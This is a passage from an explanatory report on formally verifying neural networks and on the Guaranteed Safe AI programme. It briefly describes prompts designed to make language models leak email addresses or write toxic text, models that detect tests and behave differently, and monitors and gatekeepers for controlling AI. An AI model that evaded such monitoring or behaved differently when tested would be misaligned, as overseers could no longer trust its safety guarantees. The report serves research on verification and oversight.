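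Even a successful proof usually leaves out some states from which the controller works. Yang and colleagues simulated their lidar quadrotor from many states outside the certified region, and it settled at the right height from most of them.

A mistake in the code can also make a certificate look easier to find than it is. Yang and colleagues found such a mistake in an earlier method's proof for a drone with six state variables. The program should have skipped only states where all six values were within 0.1 of zero, but it skipped every state where any one of them was, which left about 47% of the box unchecked. After the original developers corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not get the training to succeed. Shi and colleagues later trained and verified an agent for the same drone.

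### Agents designed for the proof

Researchers can in principle find a certificate for an agent that already exists, as Lechner and colleagues showed on their two tasks. But the larger Lyapunov results come from agents trained together with a certificate. Yang and colleagues also verified four agents from an earlier project, which had been trained with certificates too. On the hardest one, α,β-CROWN took 217 seconds, compared with 1,935 for the original verifier.

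Joint training affects the design of the agent as well as its weights. Yang and colleagues subtract the network's own output at the target from every action and then add the action that holds the system there, so the agent's action at the target is exactly right. An ordinary network's action there would probably be slightly off. If the agent in the first example used u = −0.5x + 0.01, the system would settle at 0.02 instead of 0, and no Lyapunov function for the target 0 could exist. Researchers would then have to prove convergence to a small region around the target, as Lechner and colleagues do.

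## What can be proved about transformers

The Lyapunov proofs in the previous section cover agents with a few dozen neurons. Language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. Large ones have billions of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. None of the closed-loop proofs described so far covers a network near that size. Verifiers can handle larger networks when they only check a single pass through the network.

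### The largest networks with proofs

The annual competition for open-loop verifiers gives the best picture of how far. These are the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on six of the benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
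| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16 classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The largest network is VGG16, an image classifier from 2014. For each photograph, the property to be proved is that small changes to certain pixels don't change the label. Some cases change a single pixel and others change all of them. A proof doesn't cover other photographs or show that the original label was right.

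The two vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG16, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their cases undecided. In each case, it tried to determine whether the label stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The networks have two and three layers, and they classify only about 60% of their 32-by-32-pixel colour images correctly. They cut each image into 4 or 16 patches, which play the role that words play in a language model.

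The 125 proofs don't come from a representative sample of images. The benchmark excludes images with known counterexamples and images that a simple method could already verify. It also limits each case to 100 seconds, whereas the limit for the VGG16 cases averaged 20 minutes.

The image generators show that the number of varying inputs can matter more than the number of parameters. Some of these networks also contain vision transformers, yet three tools settled every case. Only five inputs vary, each within a small range.

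Transformers have also caused errors in verifiers. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool Marabou was unsound on these same two networks. The solver it relied on could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected. The benchmark is poor at catching such errors because its designers had removed the images with known counterexamples.

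A tool can also verify more properties if it gives up certainty. In 2025, NNV reported 190 proofs on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN, but its method for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding errors in the counterexamples, they counted 19 of the 190 proofs as wrong.

The largest networks were no bigger in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists the same vision transformers and VGG16 network as before. α,β-CROWN won again, and a two-person team came second with a verifier they built in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

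### Why attention is hard to bound

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token (a word, a piece of a word or an image patch). Each of these is a list of numbers. To update one token, the layer multiplies that token's query by every token's key, which gives each token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The result is the weighted average of the tokens' values.

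A ReLU layer multiplies uncertain inputs by known weights, whereas an attention layer multiplies uncertain values by each other. For example, if a query and a key both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, their product is x², which lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that bounds the query and key separately has to allow for products as low as −1.

Softmax causes a similar loss. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average is exactly 10 whatever the weights are. A verifier that doesn't account for the weights adding up to 1 computes a range from 2.4 to 17.6 and passes it on to the next layer.

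Splitting also helps less than it does with ReLUs. A ReLU consists of two straight lines, so splitting it into "on" and "off" cases leaves no error. Products and exponentials are curved, so splitting their range reduces the error but never removes it. For the same reason, integer programming cannot encode them exactly with a few linear constraints.

The number of attention scores grows with the square of the input's length. Sixteen patches give 256 scores for each attention head (one copy of the attention operation), and 1,000 tokens give a million. Transformers usually also divide each token's numbers by a measure of their spread, which adds another operation that combines two uncertain quantities. The vision transformer benchmark replaces this step with one that uses fixed numbers.

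### How hard the problem is in theory

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. Many verification problems contain this one. For example, to prove that a transformer accepts only correctly formatted messages, a verifier has to show that the transformer accepts no badly formatted ones.

| What the problem allows | Difficulty |
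|---|---|
| Texts of any length, exact numbers | undecidable |
| Texts of any length, precision that grows slowly with length | undecidable |
| Texts of at most n tokens | NP-complete, or NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in digits |
| Texts of any length, a fixed number of bits per number | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

The third row has two answers because complexity theory measures computation relative to the length of the question. A limit of 1,000,000 tokens takes only seven digits to write, so the computation can be exponential in the length of the question even if it is manageable relative to the million tokens.

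NEXPTIME is the class of problems in which the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. Mathematicians have proved that no fast algorithm exists for NEXPTIME-hard problems, whereas one might still exist for the NP-complete problems of the earlier sections if P = NP.

Real language models belong in the lower half of the table because they use a fixed number of bits and accept texts of limited length, so such questions about them are decidable in principle. But Sälzer and colleagues call an automatic method that is both sound and complete "practically intractable" for fixed-width transformers in general. They point out that their undecidability theorem does not rule out incomplete methods.

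Their theorems concern encoders, which read a text and give one answer. They left out the more powerful encoder-decoder design because almost every such question about it is easy to prove undecidable.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy over all possible inputs. This is a global result, unlike a proof about small changes to one image, which is local. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

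Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention layer with one head, no ReLUs, and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and the transformers were right on 99.92% of them on average.

The simplest proof, brute force, runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion.

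To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues examined how the networks work. The attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers, hardly affected by their order, and the rest of the network copies whatever the attention layer selects. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4. If the input is 5, 12, 40 and 41, then 41 gets about 77% of the weight and 40 gets nearly all the rest.

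The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes an average. In the input 12, 30, 50, 20, the largest number is 50 and the last is 20. If the network answers 50 when the other two numbers are both 12, and also when they are both 30, then it must also answer 50 when one is 12 and the other is 30. (The full argument also checks inputs with extra copies of 50 or 20.) The proof therefore needs to consider only combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, of these. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

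Proofs can be made even shorter by considering only two numbers at a time. This requires bounding parts of the network separately and adding up the worst cases, which ignores how the parts depend on each other and makes the bound less precise. One trick recovers some of the lost precision. Suppose the total is f + g, with f = y and g = −y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. The y cancels, so the total is never below −1. Bounding f and g separately gives minimums of 0 and −11, so the proof can show only that the total is at least −11. If we first move the part of g that depends on y into f, then f becomes 0, g becomes z, and the bound is −1 again.

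| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time, with the trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. This is still a large loss if errors matter. The networks are wrong on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, but the cubic proof allows for almost 800,000 errors, and the 70% proof for five million.

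Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that the bounds were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the method to test explanations, since a good explanation of a network should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. It lists two follow-up papers that use the same approach.

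The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A product of several matrices determines the attention scores, and almost all of this product follows one simple pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next. Replacing the finished product with that pattern causes only a small error. Replacing each matrix with a simple pattern before multiplying would take less computation, and each replacement also causes only a small error. But the proof must cover the case where these errors combine in the worst possible way, so the resulting bound on the error is orders of magnitude too large and the proved accuracy drops to a useless level. Reachability tools have the same problem over many time steps, and here it appears within a single layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

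Still, the cubic proof scales much better than brute force. Its work grows with the cube of the vocabulary and the square of the number of tokens, while the work for brute force grows exponentially with the number of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 100 tokens, brute force would have to run the network on 100,000¹⁰⁰ inputs, or 10⁵⁰⁰, which is too many for any computer. The cubic proof would take very roughly 10¹⁹ operations, which a modern graphics processor could do in a few hours. But its argument applies only to one-layer networks without ReLUs, and the result is useful only because these networks solve a very simple task. Gross and colleagues leave larger models and more complex tasks to future work.

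### Estimates in place of proofs

One possible way around the noise is to replace worst-case guarantees with the "typical-case heuristic guarantees" that Gross and colleagues suggest. They cite *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Christiano founded to work on such problems, funded the compact-proofs project.

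The idea is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related. Suppose a network adds up 100 small errors, each between −1 and 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100, but if the errors are unrelated and spread evenly over their range, the total is typically about 6. Such an estimate could stay useful across many layers where a worst-case bound would not.

An estimate that assumes errors are unrelated is weaker than a proof because a newly discovered link between the errors can overturn it. This is a serious weakness for alignment, where one concern is a model that behaves badly only in rare situations. Many parts of such a network might act together in exactly those situations, so the estimate could miss the problem entirely. Somebody would first have to find the mechanism that causes the bad behaviour and then include it in the estimate.

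### Bounds for real language models

The competition includes one benchmark about language, but its proofs don't cover the language model. The benchmark concerns medical questions and questions about whether a chatbot is human. A transformer turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with 128 ReLUs classifies the list. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the small network gives every point in the box the same label. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples to the other 647. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and the box may miss rewordings the designers didn't try.

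*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) verified properties of whole language models with up to 70 billion parameters. It avoids having to bound attention by fixing the prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers to one prompt form a tree. BEAVER explores this tree, always continuing from the most probable unfinished answer, and checks each finished answer against the property.

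Suppose finished answers with a total probability of 70% satisfy the property, others totaling 20% violate it, and BEAVER has not yet resolved the remaining 10%. The probability that an answer satisfies the property must then be between 70% and 80%. These bounds hold whenever the search stops, and more searching can only tighten them. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that no other order of exploration resolves every answer above a given probability with fewer passes through the model.

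The tests covered five open models and three kinds of prompt, with 300 prompts of each kind. Each prompt combines a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. Depending on the kind of prompt, a violation means revealing a real email address from a leaked collection, writing code that a security scanner flags, or writing text that a classifier rates as toxic. A prompt counts as risky if the bounds on the probability of a violation show that it is above 10%, as safe if they show that it is at most 10%, and as undecided if they show neither.

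| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that samples answers and adds up their probabilities, using less than a quarter as many passes through the model.

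The answers were at most 16 tokens long for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything the model would write after that. Even for such short answers, much of the probability stayed unresolved. On toxicity, the unresolved share averaged between about 22% and 39%, depending on the model. This precision is enough to show that a model often misbehaves, but proving that it misbehaves less than once in a million answers would require resolving almost all of the probability.

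Because BEAVER's result holds for one prompt at a time, Wadhwa and colleagues add a statistical step to cover more. They drew the 300 prompts at random from a larger collection, so the share of risky prompts in the sample limits what the share in the collection can plausibly be. Qwen3-4B had 54 risky toxicity prompts, or 18%, which implies with 95% confidence that at least 14% of the whole collection is risky. For Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, the figure is at least 83%. For email addresses, it is at least 42% for every model. (The paper's introduction gives 42% for all three tasks, but the detailed results support it only for this one.)

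Other researchers use purely statistical certificates, which sample answers as well as prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues cite examples that cover bias, the risks of long conversations and an agent's choice of tools. These methods work for a model of any size, even one whose weights are secret. If 300 randomly chosen runs contain no failure, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million runs without a failure. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only if real use resembles the test, so it can fail for a model that detects tests and behaves differently during them.

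BEAVER also covers models that reason in writing before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled such reasoning from two models and then bounded the probability of each possible answer. In the coding task, they looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security scanner. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of failing, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

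### From a single answer to an agent

Language models now often work as agents that run programs, read web pages and exchange messages with people. The closed loop for such an agent has the same parts as the loop for a car, but each part is far larger.

The state includes the context, which is all the text in the model's current input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible contexts of 100 tokens, and agents often work with contexts of many thousands of tokens. The largest certificate proof in the previous section split its states into 2.7 billion pieces, which is less than 10¹⁰.

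A large number of inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof. In the vision transformer benchmark, each of the 3,072 colour values can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same. This gives as many as 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, and α,β-CROWN covers them all in under 100 seconds. It can do so because the images are nearly identical and one set of bounds fits them all. Contexts aren't close to each other in this way. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, and a box wide enough to contain every token would make the bounds useless.

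The context also grows with every step, so the loop doesn't return to an earlier state until old text is dropped from the context. An invariant would have to be a property of texts that every step preserves, such as "the context contains no password".

The agent's environment consists of programs, websites and people. The simplest sound model of this environment allows any text as a reply. The proof then has to cover every message someone could write to mislead the agent, and the property may well be false for some of them. Building a narrower model would require specifying which replies are possible, and nobody has equations for what a person will write.

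An agent may also take thousands of steps. BEAVER's definition of a safe prompt allows a 10% chance of a violation. If an agent ran that risk at every step, the chance of at least one violation in ten steps could be as high as 65%. To keep the total below 0.1% over 1,000 steps, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million in every context the agent could reach.

### What more computing power would change

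More computing power would probably help most with the obstacle of network size. Llama-3.3-70B has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG16, and the time to compute CROWN's bounds in one pass grows roughly in proportion to the time to run the network. More computing power would also let BEAVER settle many of the prompts it left open and let statisticians test more runs.

It would help less with attention and with long answers. More layers make the bounds looser, and the number of pieces needed to tighten them can grow exponentially. The number of answers BEAVER has to explore also grows quickly with their length.

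Checking all contexts one by one will stay impossible. A computer that ran the model a billion times per second could check every three-token context in 12 days, but would need about 3,000 years to check every four-token context. A computer 100,000 times faster could check contexts only one token longer in the same time.

Only a better argument can overcome this, as the cubic proof did for finding the largest of four numbers. Finding such an argument takes research into what the network does, rather than calculation. AI systems may speed up that research, as they have already sped up writing verifiers. More computing power would not provide the environment model or the specification either.

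## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs about powerful systems in a modelled world

A verifier that can't check a large language model may still be able to check what the model produces. If a language model designs a cruise control, for example, the verifier can check the finished controller and ignore the billions of parameters that produced it. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of research projects based on this idea. Dalrymple and colleagues named it and set out its general framework in 2024. Tegmark and Omohundro presented an earlier version in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that only proofs can guarantee human control of AI with general, human-like abilities.

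Dalrymple and colleagues compare current AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. After engineers developed a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The researchers want developers of high-risk AI to provide comparable evidence of safety, with a stated level of risk and explicit assumptions, instead of a list of tests the system has passed.

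### Checking the plan instead of the planner

The framework consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. If engineers know only that the chance of a dangerous gust is between 1% and 3%, the set contains a distribution for every value in that range, and a sound guarantee must hold for all of them. Probabilities for human behaviour are often unknown, so the model can instead list what people might do, and the guarantee must hold whatever they choose.

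The specification gives each controller a score between 0 and 1 in a given world model, such as the probability that it never causes a crash. The verifier computes this score or a bound on it. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the choice of acceptable scores to public deliberation.

In the most ambitious version, producing a guarantee would work roughly like this:

1. People write the world model and the specification with the help of AI, and experts audit both.
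2. A powerful AI system proposes a plan or a controller, along with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted program checks the proof and rejects the proposal if the proof is wrong.
4. The controller runs for a limited time while a monitor compares what happens with the world model's predictions.
5. If the two disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over.

Nobody has to understand or trust the AI system in the second step, because the checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. A proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to inspect.

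Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model may be simpler than the AI system that acts in it. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than any program that plays chess well. They acknowledge that researchers will have to find out whether this is true in each area of use.

### How strong the guarantee would be

The 2024 paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales have different lengths, so a 5 on one scale isn't equivalent to a 5 on another.

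| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions are implicit in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | human judges' intuitions | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned model of causes and effects, tested against human-made models | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standardised tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten, for limited properties | randomised tests built from a template |
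| 4 | models proved consistent with the laws of physics | logic, with networks defining some concepts | automated search for failures, from outside |
| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | the same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | handwritten, for comprehensive properties | sampling that would eventually cover every input |
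| 7 | – | everything people might want, in every context | the same, starting where failures are likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | the same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider Levels 8 to 10 necessary for a strong guarantee. Many of the closed-loop proofs in earlier sections reach Level 9. Their specifications are usually Level 3 because they are handwritten and cover a single property, such as a safe gap. The world model is the weakest part of the camera proofs. An image generator trained on simulator pictures is close to Level 1, and researchers have measured differences between such generated worlds and the simulators they imitate.

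Specifications at the higher levels would need formal definitions of concepts such as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a causal definition, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and another available action would have led to a better one. Suppose a patient's condition would normally be 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a medical AI recommends a drug that leaves the patient at 0.4 when another drug would have led to 0.7. By this definition, the recommendation was harmful. Someone still has to choose the scale and the default, and the world model has to predict correctly what the other drug would have done.

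The guarantee can also account for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A controller proven to meet an n-step specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The proof doesn't provide a value for ε, so engineers have to justify one with evidence from the real system.

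### A self-driving car

Dalrymple and colleagues outline eight applications, from translating computer programs to stabilising the climate. One is a self-driving car whose AI components recognise objects, predict traffic and plan the route.

The specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules with priorities. For instance, avoiding a collision might take priority over staying in the lane, so the car could leave its lane to avoid a pedestrian. The rules apply to the whole car rather than to its learned parts.

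The world model is a set of driving scenarios. Each one describes the car's own parts, the road, the weather, the time of day and the behaviour of other road users. Experts would write some of these descriptions, and the car's developers would learn others from data. The verifier has to show that the car follows the rulebook in every scenario, or bound the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose the scenarios include rain but not thick fog, and the car drives into fog. The monitor detects that visibility is lower than the scenarios assume, which means the main guarantee no longer applies. Switching the controller off would be dangerous in a moving car, so a backup takes over and follows a smaller set of rules, such as slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. The backup has its own proof, which depends on weaker assumptions. This works only if the monitor detects the fog while the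 backup can still stop the car safely.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to build the tools for this approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple was its first director.

The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as AI designed to identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. The programme would demonstrate gatekeepers in areas such as energy and medicine. ARIA hoped these demonstrations would help create a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. By April 2025, nine teams were working on the applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

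ARIA then changed the plan twice because general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected. It had intended to fund a team, chosen by competition, to train specialised models for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary models now seemed likely to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not select none of the applicants. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved £18 million into tools for writing, storing and checking proofs.

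ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers wouldn't make high-risk AI openly available, but this had proved wrong. Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It would use AI to produce verified software and hardware, starting with systems that attackers might target.

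By December 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They ranged from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA had accepted applications until 1 July, so the projects were at most a few months old.

One of the earlier teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and began working with companies to test them. ARIA doesn't yet list a deployed system with a quantitative safety guarantee among the programme's results.

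Cybersecurity suits formal methods because software follows rules that people have written down. Ammann cites an earlier programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. But the new plan has a more modest aim than the original, because verified software can protect a power grid against a hostile AI system without making the AI system itself safe.

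### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that the approach is very unlikely to produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near future. Dickson's first objection is that a proof is about symbols, not the world. The engineers behind the Perseverance Mars rover used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about a transistor failing in the rover's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

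*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a member of the group behind the 2024 paper, answers Dickson. It accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. A model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature, and a proof based on that limit is valid as long as the limit is correct. One of its examples is a table-tennis robot trained in simulation. The developers approximated the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people.

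This defence works where engineers can justify the limit. For example, tyres and brakes limit how quickly a car can stop. The robot is weaker evidence, because its developers had no proven bound on the error from the springs. The reply acknowledges this and suggests a monitor and a backup controller.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) proposed a small test of such physical proofs, a mechanical lock that can be proven impossible to pick. A critic offered to bet up to $10,000 against some of their proposals, including the lock, predicting that by the end of 2026 it would fail or nobody would have tried to build it. The lock is a good test because it involves neither biology nor society, but its designers would still need a model that covers every tool and technique a lock-picker might use.

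Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body. In 2022, researchers simulated a simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a virus may take years to show its effects. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

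Defenders reply that they want to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It could, for instance, refuse any sequence that a regulator has not digitally signed. The proof would then cover the machine's software, cryptography and hardware, and the regulator's experts would still decide which sequences are safe.

This is a good answer for the synthesiser, but the 2024 paper does propose what Dickson attacked. One of its eight applications is an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. That would require the biological model that Dickson considers out of reach.

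A useful narrow property is harder to find for misinformation, Dickson's other main example. A chatbot's developer can't know whether someone will put the chatbot's answer in a speech or an email, or whom the answer will mislead. Even a genuine photograph can deceive people when shown out of context. If the world model allowed for every possible human reaction, the verifier would reject nearly every answer.

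Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. They reason that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires an accurate picture of the world. If AI can have such a picture, they conclude, people can build one too. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous system needs to predict the effects of only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan that could cause harm. The system's knowledge may also be spread across a network that nobody can audit.

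### Missing data and uncertain identity

Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. Dickson points out that scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that complete data is necessary only for exact predictions. The closed-loop proofs in earlier sections support this, because each covers a whole set of starting states without requiring anyone to know which one is correct. But verification can fail when that set is too large. JuliaReach could verify the docking spacecraft only after its developers had halved the range of starting velocities. Uncertainty about a person or a society is much greater and involves many more variables.

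The two sides also disagree about what defenders are promising. Dickson took them to mean a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, now the science and technology lead of ARIA's programme, replied that the framework requires a limit on the probability of harm, and that this limit can be above zero. The 2024 paper supports this reading. But the limit is only as reliable as the world model it is based on.

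Dickson's last objection applies even if the model and the proof are perfect. A buyer can't easily tell whether a DNA synthesiser matches the one described in the proof, because the manufacturer may have made a mistake or added a hidden function. With an online chatbot, the user can't even see the machine running it. Dickson concludes that physical systems with proofs would need intensive and continuous inspections.

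Defenders have suggested hardware that makes tampering detectable. Tegmark and Omohundro propose devices that erase their secret keys if anyone tries to open them, so an altered machine could no longer identify itself as the original. This would help against later tampering, but someone would still have to check that the factory built the right device. Ammann's 2026 plan lists the problem among the programme's open challenges and mentions cryptographic methods that might let outsiders check a proof without seeing a company's secrets.

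The 2025 Singapore Consensus supports Dickson's view of the present, judging that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about the most capable general-purpose systems. Some people who expect AI to be extremely dangerous are also skeptical of proofs. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a proof about how a superintelligent AI will behave can fail because people may be wrong about how the world works.

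### When AI writes the proofs

Formal proofs used to require years of work by a few specialists. Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote in August 2024 that many researchers expected that within about two years AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates. They argued this would make verified software and hardware cheap enough for general use.

AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it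 as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Reading 17 million lines at one per second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days. Nobody needs to do this to trust the result, because a small program checks the steps. People do need to check that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. Guaranteed Safe AI needs this same division of work, in which an untrusted AI system produces a proof that anyone can check.

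The evidence for verified software is less complete. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The test shows that AI can write large programs, but Ammann uses it to illustrate how far verification has fallen behind. ARIA's new projects will test whether AI can also produce proofs for software in everyday use. The Riemann proof makes this plausible, since Lean can check proofs about programs the same way it checks proofs about numbers.

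Automating proofs solves only part of the problem. If a team verifying a chemical plant's controller has accurate equations and an agreed pressure limit but can't afford specialists to write the proof, AI can do that work. If the equations leave out a reaction that slowly corrodes the tank, the AI will prove the theorem just as easily, but the tank may still burst. If the team limits pressure but forgets to limit toxic emissions, a controller that releases poisonous gas to lower the pressure can pass the check. Proving the Riemann hypothesis involves neither problem, because it requires no model of the physical world and the hypothesis was precisely stated long ago.

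In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs but doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications. AI can do some of that work too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to write world models as readable programs, criticise specifications, and find cases where two specifications differ. This saves labour and may reveal mistakes. But no tool like Lean can confirm that a model matches a real tank, which requires measurements, or that a specification includes everything people care about, which requires human judgement.

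More capable AI can also make a gap in the specification more dangerous. A strong system that searches through millions of designs is more likely than a weak one to find a design that releases the gas. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications have to be especially accurate for systems that are good at optimisation. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

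Certificates for neural controllers can also take a lot of computation to check. Ammann's plan relies partly on learned certificates, on the grounds that checking one takes far less computation than finding it. This is true of a Lean proof, but the final check for the lidar quadrotor in the section on certificates involved 2.7 billion pieces, even though the system had only eight state variables. A better prover might find a certificate that is easier to check, but such a certificate might not exist.

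### Blocking unsafe actions

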